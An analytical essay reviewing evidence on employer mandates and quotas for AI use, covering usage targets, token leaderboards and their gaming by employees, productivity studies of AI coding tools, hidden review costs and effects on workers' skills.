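After three months, branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, and headquarters lowered the target to 100 without looking at how employees were using the assistant. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches took this as a guideline and waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July and eight more by December, while 15 kept enforcing the old target for the rest of the year.

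The confusion created something close to an experiment. The researchers compared employees in branches that had moved to 100 with employees in branches still on 200 in the same month, controlling for lasting differences between individuals and for company-wide events. This staggered difference-in-differences design assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends had the target not changed. The evidence for that is fairly good. The branches looked alike beforehand, their AI use and sales had been moving in parallel, and earlier AI use did not predict when a branch switched.

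| Monthly outcome per employee | Estimated effect of the lower target | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 28.7 fewer | 42.9 fewer to 16.9 fewer |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 26.0 fewer | 33.1 fewer to 19.0 fewer |
| Other, work-related queries | 2.7 fewer | 14.2 fewer to 7.5 more |
| Sales (sales staff only) | 7% higher | about 1% to 15% higher |

Total use fell by 30% of its average level, and about 90% of the fall came from repeated or off-task queries, which is close to what the simple rule predicts. Work-related queries fell by an estimated 2.7 a month. This could easily be chance, but the interval includes a loss of 14 a month, which is a lot for employees who had averaged roughly 50 to 60. The estimated loss grew to 8.7 when the researchers allowed each branch its own trend over time. The lower target probably reduced useful work only a little, though the data can't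 rule out a moderate loss.

Of the remaining queries, 18% were repeated or off-task, down from 31%. Among active users, 25% now exceeded the target by more than a tenth, up from 5%, so more people seem to have been using the assistant because they wanted to. There was still a spike, however, now at 100 queries, with 11% submitting exactly that number.

Employees responded differently depending on how they had treated the old quota. Those who had never finished a month near 200 kept their total use about the same, but made 13 fewer low-quality queries and 14 more useful ones. The simple rule can't explain why useful queries would increase when the quota falls, but the increase fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea that effort spent on a measured task reduces the effort spent on other tasks.

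Workers who had been near 200 queries cut about 39 low-quality queries a month and about 20 that counted as work-related. Those 20 may have been useful queries that the quota had sustained, or filler that looked like work.

### How much to make of the sales result

The 7% rise in sales has attracted the most attention, but it deserves some caution. Gong and colleagues could observe individual output only for sales staff, just over 500 people in eight branches. Eight branches are few for this kind of comparison, but the result held when they used a statistical method suited to few groups and when they dropped each branch in turn.

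The size of the effect is harder to explain. In the same data, each extra low-quality query in a month was associated with about 0.025% lower sales. Sales staff cut about 28 of these queries, which by that measure would account for a gain of about 0.7%, a tenth of the estimate. The association may miss part of the harm if, for example, employees rushing to fill a quota in the last days of the month neglected customers when they should have been closing deals. Alternatively, the true effect may be near the bottom of the interval. The researchers mention the month-end rush, time saved and better use of the assistant as possible causes, but they cannot separate them.

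The study provides less evidence on whether the original mandate was a good idea. The company imposed it everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group without a quota. Some employees who first used the assistant in April would surely have tried it anyway, since it had been available for only a month. The researchers tested only a cut from 200 to 100, so the effect of a quota of 50, or of no quota, is unknown.

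Lütke's argument for practice depends on employees becoming more skilled at using AI, but no one tested whether they did. Prompts became clearer after the cut, but that could be just because people stopped sending junk prompts. The researchers also don't know whether employees used the answers they got.

### Token leaderboards

Technology companies tend to count tokens rather than queries, and several ranked their employees instead of setting a quota. Employees have no reason to produce filler once they have met a quota, but on a leaderboard more tokens may always raise their rank. Gaming is also harder to spot from the counts alone, because a leaderboard has no threshold for them to cluster around.

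An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 people, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend." Gergely wrote in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the people it covered used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. That would cost about $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, though he assumes Meta pays far less. According to Gizmodo, the top user used 281 billion tokens, which is about 400 times the average per employee. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that people near the top were producing throwaway work, and that careless AI-written code seemed to have caused some outages.

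Microsoft has had a similar ranking since January 2026. Very senior engineers, who had previously written little code, appeared in the top five. Some vice presidents made the top 20 despite spending most of the day in meetings. This could mean that AI lets senior people build things again, or that they have the most freedom to spend.

Workers with no interest in the ranking also felt pressure to use AI. One fairly new Microsoft engineer told Gergely that he inflated his numbers because he was afraid of seeming to use too little AI. He asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it build prototypes he planned to throw away, and gave the agent jobs he knew he could do faster by hand. Most of this would have counted as work-related under the Hong Kong researchers' test.

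Salesforce came closer to a true quota. Engineers had a widget that showed their spending next to a minimum expected amount, at one point $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. They could also look up what any colleague had spent. Gergely reports that many worked out the average and aimed slightly above it. If enough people do that, the average rises, and everyone has to spend more the next month to stay above it. Some met the minimum by asking the AI tools for software unrelated to their jobs.

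At Amazon, a leaderboard ranked activity on Kiro, the company's AI tool for developers, and some employees set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb it. Amazon had told staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but Roytburg reports that several employees told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching anyway. Their suspicion had some basis, since one employee told 404 Media that they cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough.

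### Why the leaderboards closed

Evidence is mixed on whether Meta and Amazon closed their leaderboards because employees were gaming them, and it is thin for Meta.

Meta's leaderboard disappeared two days after The Information wrote about it. The notice left on the page attributed this to people sharing its data outside the company, and a Meta spokesperson added that the employee who built it had chosen to take it down, according to Fortune (2026). Meta kept a separate official dashboard for software engineers. Explanations other than Meta's may be right. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) attributes the closure to concern about rewarding consumption, and Gergely suspects that the company noticed the waste.

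Amazon said it shut down the leaderboard because it had achieved its aim of getting employees to use AI. Several employees told 404 Media that they suspected the reasons were the cheating and the cost. Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* reports that Treadwell, the senior vice president who asked staff not to use AI for the sake of using it, told them the leaderboard had been created with "good intentions." His request only makes sense if people had been using AI that way, so gaming was very likely at least part of the reason for the shutdown.

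LeadDev's headline also lists Microsoft among the companies that killed their leaderboards. The article's evidence is Parikh's email against tokenmaxxing, which set out budgets but did not announce that any leaderboard had closed.

Apart from the cheating, rising bills gave companies a reason to retreat. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that one unnamed company spent $500 million on Claude in a month after it failed to set limits. Landymore mentions a single employee who spent more than $150,000 a month. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that costs were climbing without a similar jump in productivity. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told O'Brien that the industry was repeating its old mistake of judging programmers by lines of code.

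A spending cap controls costs better than it prevents gaming, because employees can still send cheap, pointless queries. The medical-device company's quota counted queries, not tokens, so a tight budget would hardly have affected the filler there. A cap also lets workers show off how little they spend. If managers start to praise low spending, people may avoid expensive uses that are worth the money.

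Many employers still track token use. In LeadDev's survey for its 2026 report on AI, 58% of respondents said their organisation measured the impact of AI by token use, but 57% said token use was ineffective at showing real value. Only 19% called tokenmaxxing effective.

### What a crude count is good for

Defenders of counting reasonably reply that people need a push to try something new and that a crude push is better than none. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thinks Amazon's version sounded unhealthy, but he told Roytburg that most people are set in their ways and will not change without an incentive. The medical-device company's experience partly supports him, since first use rose quickly once there was a quota. It rose again briefly when branches lowered the target, which suggests that a target of 200 may have put some people off starting.

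Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, goes much further. He said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result, and that there should be no limit. This is a single example, chosen because the engineer is the best. He may have found valuable ways to spend a lot of tokens, but a middling engineer who spends as much won't necessarily become outstanding.

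Terkowitz, one of those defending Amazon's approach, admits that token and adoption counts are "deeply flawed" and could do harm as targets. But he also writes that they correlate well with the outputs that matter, and that he expects this to continue for some time. The correlation may well hold for Amazon's teams today, but it comes from a period in which many people used AI because it helped. Under Goodhart's law, such correlations can break once people's careers depend on the number.

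Usage counts seem to be most useful early on, when an employer wants to know whether people have started. Angie Jones, who led work on AI tools at the payments company Block, told LeadDev that she tracked tokens while adoption was in doubt and "threw it out" afterwards because it didn't measure productivity. A count near zero is also more informative than a high one, because someone can inflate a count in an afternoon, but a worker whose count is zero isn't using the approved tool, although they may be using another. Ankit Jain, who runs a community of senior engineers, thinks the mistake was "letting an onboarding metric be used for performance-management."

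Later on, managers can still use a count to decide whom to talk to. Shopify's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that he checks in with the biggest spenders to ask what they are doing. The company renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that people would stop competing, and it cuts off anyone whose spending spikes within a day until they confirm that they meant it. This has caught runaway agents and exposed bugs. Thawar also found it more useful to look at who had the highest cost per token than at who spent the most overall, because the people with expensive tokens turned out to be doing interesting, in-depth work. He may be biased because he is describing his own system, but anyone padding their numbers there would have to explain them to him.

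Terkowitz has similarly told Amazon's managers to look at the 10% of people who use AI least, to understand why, and the 10% who use it most, to see whether they are delivering more. He writes that an engineer who can explain why current tools do not help has made "a finding, not a failing." Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that the company has also adopted a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This is closer to what Amazon wants than a token total, though someone still has to decide what counts as useful.

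An employer that does set a quota can at least check the counts for gaming. A spike at the target and a rush in the last week of the month are strong signs of it, and both are visible without reading anyone's queries. The medical-device company already had these figures when it set its quota at 100. Counting by team would also help, because one person's filler queries add little to a team's total and bring that person almost no benefit.

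Leaders at Honeycomb, a software company, asked staff to try to double their impact with AI. The engineers' first question was how anyone would measure that, but the company did not adopt a formal measure. Emily Nakashima, the senior vice president of engineering, told LeadDev that the company relies on people's own reports, which match fairly well what she sees in their work. She adds that this requires a high level of trust, which a company that fines people for making too few queries has probably lost.

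A count that is supposed to carry no reward also stays informative only while workers believe that nobody will use it against them, and Amazon's experience suggests that an assurance from management is not enough. Its October memo may not help, because Terkowitz also tells engineers that it is appropriate to use these metrics, with care, when they think about their careers. Amazon still has a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, so even an engineer who has documented a good reason not to use it would be wise to open the tool each week.

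## Whether the required use is useful

A worker can meet a quota for AI use without any filler queries and still get less done than before. AI speeds up some tasks and slows down others, and a requirement to use it on everything includes the tasks it slows down.

### When AI saves time on a task

Suppose a worker could do a task unaided in *U* minutes. With AI, the worker spends *I* minutes giving instructions and *C* minutes checking the result. With probability *p* the result is no good, and the worker then spends *R* minutes redoing the task. On average, AI saves time when

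*I* + *C* + *p* × *R* < *U*

If a task takes an hour by hand and a failed attempt means starting again, *R* is also 60. With 10 minutes of instructing, 15 minutes of checking and an AI that fails three times in ten, the expected time is 10 + 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 43 minutes, a saving of 17. For another hour-long task that needs 25 minutes of checking and on which the AI fails six times in ten, the expected time is 10 + 25 + 0.6 × 60 = 71 minutes, a loss of 11.

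Requiring AI on every task saves time on the first kind of task and loses time on the second. In a job with equal numbers of both, the rule saves an average of 3 minutes a task, while using AI only on the first kind would save 8.5. If more than about 61% of the tasks are of the second kind, the rule makes the worker slower overall. A worker who is free to choose can avoid losing time, provided he can tell the two kinds apart before he starts.

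When redoing a task takes as long as doing it unaided, the condition becomes *p* < 1 − (*I* + *C*)/*U*. AI is then worth using if it fails less than 58% of the time in the first case and less than 42% in the second. A tool that fails 50% of the time would therefore save time on work that is quick to check and lose time on work that is slow to check.

The condition assumes that checking catches every failure, but an error that gets through can do far more harm than the loss of an hour. It also counts minutes and leaves out whether the task was worth doing. With an agent, only the minutes that need the worker's attention matter, since he can do something else while it runs.

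All of these numbers can change. Better models lower *p*, and practice can lower both *I* and *p*. Lütke's case for compulsory practice is, in effect, that workers should accept that some tasks take 71 minutes now because they will take 43 minutes later. That can be worthwhile, but only for tasks whose numbers improve, and practice improves prompting more than it shortens checking.

### Why a good average score can mislead

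An employer choosing an AI tool rarely knows how often the tool will fail on its workers' tasks, and is more likely to know its average score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. But AI can solve one problem perfectly and get a similar-looking one confidently wrong, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called "jagged intelligence." *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses an economic model to work out how this affects decisions to adopt AI.

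He compares the tool to a bridge. The pylons are problems the tool can answer correctly. Between them, its answers are guesses based on the nearest pylons, so the planks sag more on longer spans. Suppose that spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, so the average span is 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the bridge is worth crossing only when that average is below 6 metres, an engineer who relies on the 5-metre figure will open it, and the walkers will be worse off for using it.

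In the general version, the pylons stand at random places, with an average of λ per unit of distance. The average gap is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls into a gap of average length 2/λ, because long gaps contain more tasks. The average squared error within a gap is one sixth of its length. The average error is therefore 1/(6λ) if every gap counts once and 1/(3λ), twice as much, if every task counts once. Let *q* be the largest average error at which the tool is still worth using. This limit is higher when mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. Workers who cannot see the gaps gain from the tool only if λ is at least 1/(3*q*). A firm that counts every gap once will adopt it as soon as λ reaches 1/(6*q*). When λ is between these two values, the firm adopts the tool and its workers are worse off for using it.

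Better models reduce the problem, much as more pylons shorten the spans of a bridge. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres and the average span underfoot to 3.4 metres, well within the limit. But walkers still spend 80% of their time on the longer spans, so the remaining failures will keep surprising them.

How far this applies to a real firm depends on which tasks its workers do. The model spreads tasks evenly, but developers may have trained a tool most heavily on the most common kinds of work, in which case workers would meet fewer gaps than the model predicts. Some benchmarks also consist of deliberately hard problems, so their averages could understate how well a tool does on routine work. Even so, a benchmark average and a worker's experience can differ a lot, and an employer needs to test the tool on its own tasks. The research group Epoch AI did this with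 six AI models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. A model that falls short of that standard can still save an employee time, but Epoch could not have learned from the model's rank on the index which tasks to give it.

Workers who know where AI is reliable can use it on those tasks and avoid it on the rest. Gans shows that such workers gain from the tool even where everyone else should avoid it. A mandate to use AI on everything removes that choice and does the most harm to the workers who know the tool best. But learning where a tool is reliable is slow when tasks differ in many ways, and workers who never use it will not learn at all. This supports requiring workers to try AI on a wide range of their tasks and then letting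 them choose when to use it, which is much less than most mandates require.

### A company that asked for twice as much

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. Productivity was measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the paper does not name, supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

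The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. New hires do not explain the rise, since the 246 developers active in both periods increased their output by a factor of 2.15.

To estimate how much of this gain came from AI, He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design like the one in the medical-device study, based on when each developer first used the tools. They then split the gain into a jump when a developer started, a further gain that grew with accumulated use, and the effect of whatever else changed after the mandate. The effects in the table's rows multiply together.

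| Part of the increase by April 2026 | Simpler model | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to use AI | 1.15× | 1.12× |
| Accumulated use | 1.57× | 1.31× |
| Change after the mandate date | 0.95× | No separate estimate |
| Combined | 1.72× | 1.46× |

The estimated effect in the mandate's own row is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A version of the model without accumulated use put it at about 10%, which is still small next to a doubling. Developers did not start producing much more just because the email told them to. But many of them started using Claude Code in the wave that followed the email, so the mandate may well have raised output through the effects in the first two rows. The study can't settle how many developers would have started anyway, because the company introduced the tool at about the same time as the mandate and there is no similar company without a mandate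 to compare it with.

He and colleagues prefer the 1.46 figure because it compares AI users with colleagues in the same calendar month, which excludes anything that raised everyone's output at once. This may also exclude some of AI's effect, such as that of automated reviewers that served the whole company. They therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

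Stricter methods give smaller estimates of the gain. If the gain is treated as a single step, the same month-by-month comparison gives 22%. Two methods that compare users only with people who had not yet started give 18% and 14%, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, and that few non-users were left to compare with by early 2026. Of the 113 non-users, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made, so the comparison group was not entirely without AI. The evidence that AI raised output is strong, but a cautious reader could reasonably put the average gain nearer 20% than 50%.

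Developers can game a public target, so He and colleagues looked for signs of it. Splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk the pull requests, but the median grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Developers worked about one more day a month and did more work outside normal hours, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it unlikely that people were inflating their numbers, but they do not establish that the extra code was worth having. Longer pull requests may also partly reflect wordier AI code.

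### Who gained, and what it cost

The gains were very uneven. Heavy users, the top quarter by use, produced about three times as much as before. Average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. A mandate that counts log-ins may produce only light use, which would have achieved nothing at this company. Pushing light users to use AI more would not necessarily have tripled their output. He and colleagues grouped people by how much they used AI after they started, so the heavy users may have been more productive anyway or had work that suited the tools.

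The gain also depended on the type of code. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. An old codebase probably makes the break-even condition harder to meet because it takes longer to explain to the AI and to check. Everyone at the company had the same target and tools, but engineers who maintained old code had a much harder time meeting the target.

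Gains varied less by rank. They were similar for junior, senior and staff engineers and largest for managers, who had written little code before. The gap between AI users and non-users did not widen after any of three new model releases, though the comparison is imprecise because so few non-users remained.

The company set no limit on tokens, and spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Output per developer rose about 1.7 times over the same period, so the tool cost per pull request rose more than tenfold, from under $2 to about $19. If AI raised output 1.46 times, about 14 of the 44 pull requests per developer in April would not have been made without it, and each of those cost roughly $60. That is still likely to be less than an hour of an engineer's pay and overheads, so the spending could easily be worthwhile if the extra work was useful.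 But the $60 excludes spending on Cursor and the cost of reviewers' time.

He et al. call their setting close to ideal, with generous budgets, many new repositories and enthusiastic management. They regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical company would see.

### Microsoft engineers compared with themselves

A larger study gives a similar figure for Microsoft, where use varied from week to week. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 of the company's engineers for 43 weeks in 2025 and compared each engineer's weeks of heavy Copilot use with their own weeks without it. This removes lasting differences in skill or role between engineers. The study also held constant the time engineers spent in coding software and web browsers, so that a busy week would not be mistaken for a productive one.

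Compared with weeks when they didn't use Copilot, engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light use, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 40.5% more in their heaviest weeks. An employer that pushes moderate users to send more queries should not expect much further gain.

Heilman and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gain in pull requests. Using Copilot in Word or Outlook made almost no difference to the number of pull requests, as it should have if engineers were just more active in some weeks. An engineer's Copilot use predicted only a 1% to 2% difference in teammates' output, which is evidence against team deadlines having raised both use and output. The gain was largest for pull requests that touched seven or more files, so engineers were unlikely to be splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

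These tests can't rule out that engineers used Copilot most in weeks when their tasks suited it. That hardly affects whether Copilot helps people who choose when to use it, but it matters a great deal for a mandate, which would add use in the weeks when engineers had chosen to do without it, about a third of the total. In some of those weeks, engineers may have been working on 71-minute tasks.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a later study by Microsoft researchers, estimates that early adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain did not fade detectably over four months, although the estimate fell from 29% in February to 20% in March and April. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used the agents on three days and 50% more when they used them on five or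 more, so the gain kept rising with heavier use, unlike with the older tools. The researchers warn that heavy weeks may have contained easier work. They also note that their employer sells these tools and encourages its staff to use them.

### The trial that measured a slowdown

For about a year, critics of mandates could cite a randomised trial run at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had sixteen experienced programmers list 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most of the programmers used Cursor with versions of Claude that are now long out of date.

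Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%), so the slowdown could have been slight. Earlier experiments had mostly found speedups. For instance, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 96 Google engineers did a set task about 21% faster with AI, though the interval was wide.

The two results can be reconciled. METR's programmers knew their large, old codebases very well and held their work to high standards, so they were fast without AI and had a lot to check when they used it. He and colleagues point out that this explanation fits the weak gains in their company's older repositories and the stronger gains in newer ones.

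In August, METR (2025) cautioned that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a more robust lesson from its study than "AI slows down developers." One of the programmers, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, found the slowdown plausible for those tasks and models but expected people to misinterpret it.

METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, did not reproduce the slowdown found in the first. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers returning from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero.

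These figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that some refused to take part, and that METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks likely to gain most, and METR concluded that the design no longer gave reliable results.

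The newest evidence compares AI models with each other. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published at the end of November, participants spent up to eight hours speeding up a program that trains AI models. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure the gain from using AI, but it suggests that estimates of that gain go out of date quickly. The 2025 slowdown is no longer a good argument that AI makes experienced programmers slower.

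### Feeling faster

The finding from the 2025 trial that has held up is that programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Before they started, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, although they had worked 19% more slowly with it. Experts in economics and machine learning also wrongly predicted cuts, of 39% and 38% respectively.

This result means managers can't show that a tool works by citing staff who say they feel faster. They also can't simply trust workers to decide when to use it. The programmers were free not to use AI even when it was allowed, so the slowdown came from their own choices. If they had been able to tell which tasks AI would help with, allowing it should not have slowed them down.

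Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the gain in value were between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference makes sense when AI makes minor jobs quick to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, although the project hardly needed one. An employer that sets output targets based on claimed speed will therefore expect far too much useful work.

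Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown among a different group of programmers. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. The same doubts apply to the 80% of AI users in the public-sector survey who said the tools made them more productive.

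### Who does the checking

The break-even condition assumes that the worker who uses AI also checks the result, but in practice someone else often does. Suppose that in the second task, which takes 71 minutes with AI and 60 without, the author spends 10 minutes giving the instructions and sends the draft to a colleague without checking it. The colleague spends 25 minutes checking it and an average of 36 redoing it. The team has lost 11 minutes, but the author appears to have saved 50, and the work will count toward the author's output target.

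At the company with the doubling target, reviewers absorbed much of the extra load. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because more developers were submitting them as well as submitting more each. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by handing review to software:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
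|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that people approved without comment stayed at about half, but the total grew so much that the median reviewer was giving about twice as many silent approvals as before. Pull requests reviewed with comments still moved slowly. After adjusting for size, author and month, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

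It is hard to tell whether quality suffered. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures miss outages, security holes and code that will be hard to maintain, and they could stay steady for months while problems built up. Automated review may be good enough for much routine code, in which case the company has found a real saving. The company's chosen metric could not show whether it is, because a merged pull request counts the same whether or not anyone read it carefully. Reviewers who mostly click "approve" also get less practice at judging code.

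Outside software, the usual name for the problem is "workslop," meaning AI output that looks polished but does little to move the work forward. Walla's *כולנו מרגישים את זה, ועכשיו יש לזה שם* (2026), an Israeli article, cites research in which about 40% of workers had come across it in the previous month. In November Walla reported on an international study in which about 66% had spent extra time checking colleagues' faulty AI work. Colleagues handed over poor work before AI too, so not all of this extra work is new. But AI can produce a bad ten-page report in a minute, when someone once had to write all ten pages, and each recipient has to work out whether it is worth reading.

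Herrera (2026), in *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside*, reports the magazine's warning that poor AI output, besides wasting time, erodes trust between colleagues and leads to worse decisions. Lütke's complaint about "slop grenades" at Shopify concerned the same problem. Southern (2026), in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, adds that demand for people to clean up AI work is rising on freelance marketplaces, so some companies now pay separately for the checking.

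Mandates probably make workslop more common, since they push people to use AI on tasks they would otherwise have done by hand and reward them for how much they produce. This is a prediction, because none of these surveys compares workplaces with and without a mandate. An employer can reduce the risk by making workers responsible for checking their work before they send it. For code, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for human review of pull requests as well as for the number merged, and deciding in advance which pull requests can be merged without human review. A manager of paralegals or consultants has no pull request records, but could ask the people who receive AI-assisted work how long it took them to make it usable.

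## What AI use does to workers' own skills

Workers other than code reviewers may also get less practice when AI does part of their job. Critics of mandates call the result deskilling. The word covers at least four different changes, and people often cite evidence of one as evidence of another.

### Four things people call deskilling

Deskilling in the strict sense means that a worker loses a skill. For example, endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, may get worse at spotting small growths on their own if they come to rely on software that marks them. To show deskilling, a researcher has to test the same people without the tool before and after they start using it.

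Using AI can also keep a worker from gaining a skill. A new programmer who has AI fix every error may never learn to find one. He has lost no skill, so comparing him with his earlier self would show no harm and might even show progress. The useful comparison is with similar beginners who learned without AI.

Sometimes a job stops requiring a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, mention accounting software, which freed people from raw calculation to look for better ways of keeping the books. An accountant who needs less arithmetic may still be good at it, but skills that people seldom use tend to fade. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites research on pilots of automated aircraft, whose rarely practised skills deteriorated, especially mental ones such as navigation and recalling procedures.

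AI can also lead a worker to exchange one skill for another. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reports a survey that asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, mostly building for AI agents and directing them. Developers also described learning new skills with AI. These are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI tools. The survey did not test the new skills or whether the same people had become worse at writing code by hand, and showing an exchange would require both tests.

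### Why good work with AI says little about the worker

An employer with a mandate mostly sees assisted performance, which is how well a person does a task with the AI tool available. Unassisted capability is how well the same person does the task, or a new one like it, with the tool removed. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, sets out the difference in symbols. *Y* is the work produced with AI. *K*₀ is the person's unassisted capability before a period of AI use, and *K*₁ is their capability after it, including what they remember later and can apply to new problems. The effect on skill is the change between them:

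Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

Sales figures, finished documents and pull requests measure *Y*. He and colleagues found that developers' output had doubled, for example, but did not learn whether those developers could write more or less code unaided than before. *Y* can rise while *K* falls, because the tool compensates for the loss.

An experiment with about 1,000 Turkish high-school students, which Fan summarises, shows how misleading *Y* can be. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam they took alone. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better on the practice problems and showed no detectable loss on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both versions were teaching mathematics.

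Fan also explains why the data that AI companies collect can look so much better than experimental results. Most professional users already have the skills their work requires and use AI to apply them, while most experiments test students and other beginners who are still learning. The same person can be in both groups, since a senior engineer who picks up an unfamiliar programming library is a beginner with that library.

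In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 adults solved logic puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order. They worked alone at first, then some could give up a fraction of a point for an AI hint that revealed where one object belonged, and then everyone worked alone again. When the researchers used people's speed in the middle phase to predict their speed in the last one, they overestimated people who had asked for AI help and underestimated people who had not. A manager who judges staff by their assisted output could make the same mistake.

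Every group in this experiment got faster. Between the first and last phases, people without AI gained an average of 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, those for whom AI was expensive gained 1.66, and those for whom it was cheap gained 1.32. The statistical evidence for these differences is weak, and the groups were equally accurate at the end. Even if the differences are real, the people with cheap AI still improved, but less than the others. Trattner makes the general point that scoring lower than a comparison group does not show that anyone has declined from where they started, a distinction missing from many reports of AI "eroding" skills.

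### Learning something new with AI

Critics of mandates most readily cite an experiment on skill formation by Shen and Tamkin, who did the work at Anthropic. The company sells AI coding tools, so the result runs against its commercial interest. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers, mostly professionals or freelancers, who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write correct code for both. All 52 then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

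According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The widely quoted "17% lower" is therefore a gap of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score of the group without AI. The gap appeared at every level of programming experience and was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, although everyone in it completed both programs and four people in the other group did not.

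The quiz came straight after the task, so the study can't show whether the gap would have lasted. Those who worked by hand might have forgotten much of what they learned within a month, and the others might have caught up the next time they used Trio. However, the assistant was a chatbot that people had to question, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which leave the programmer less to do.

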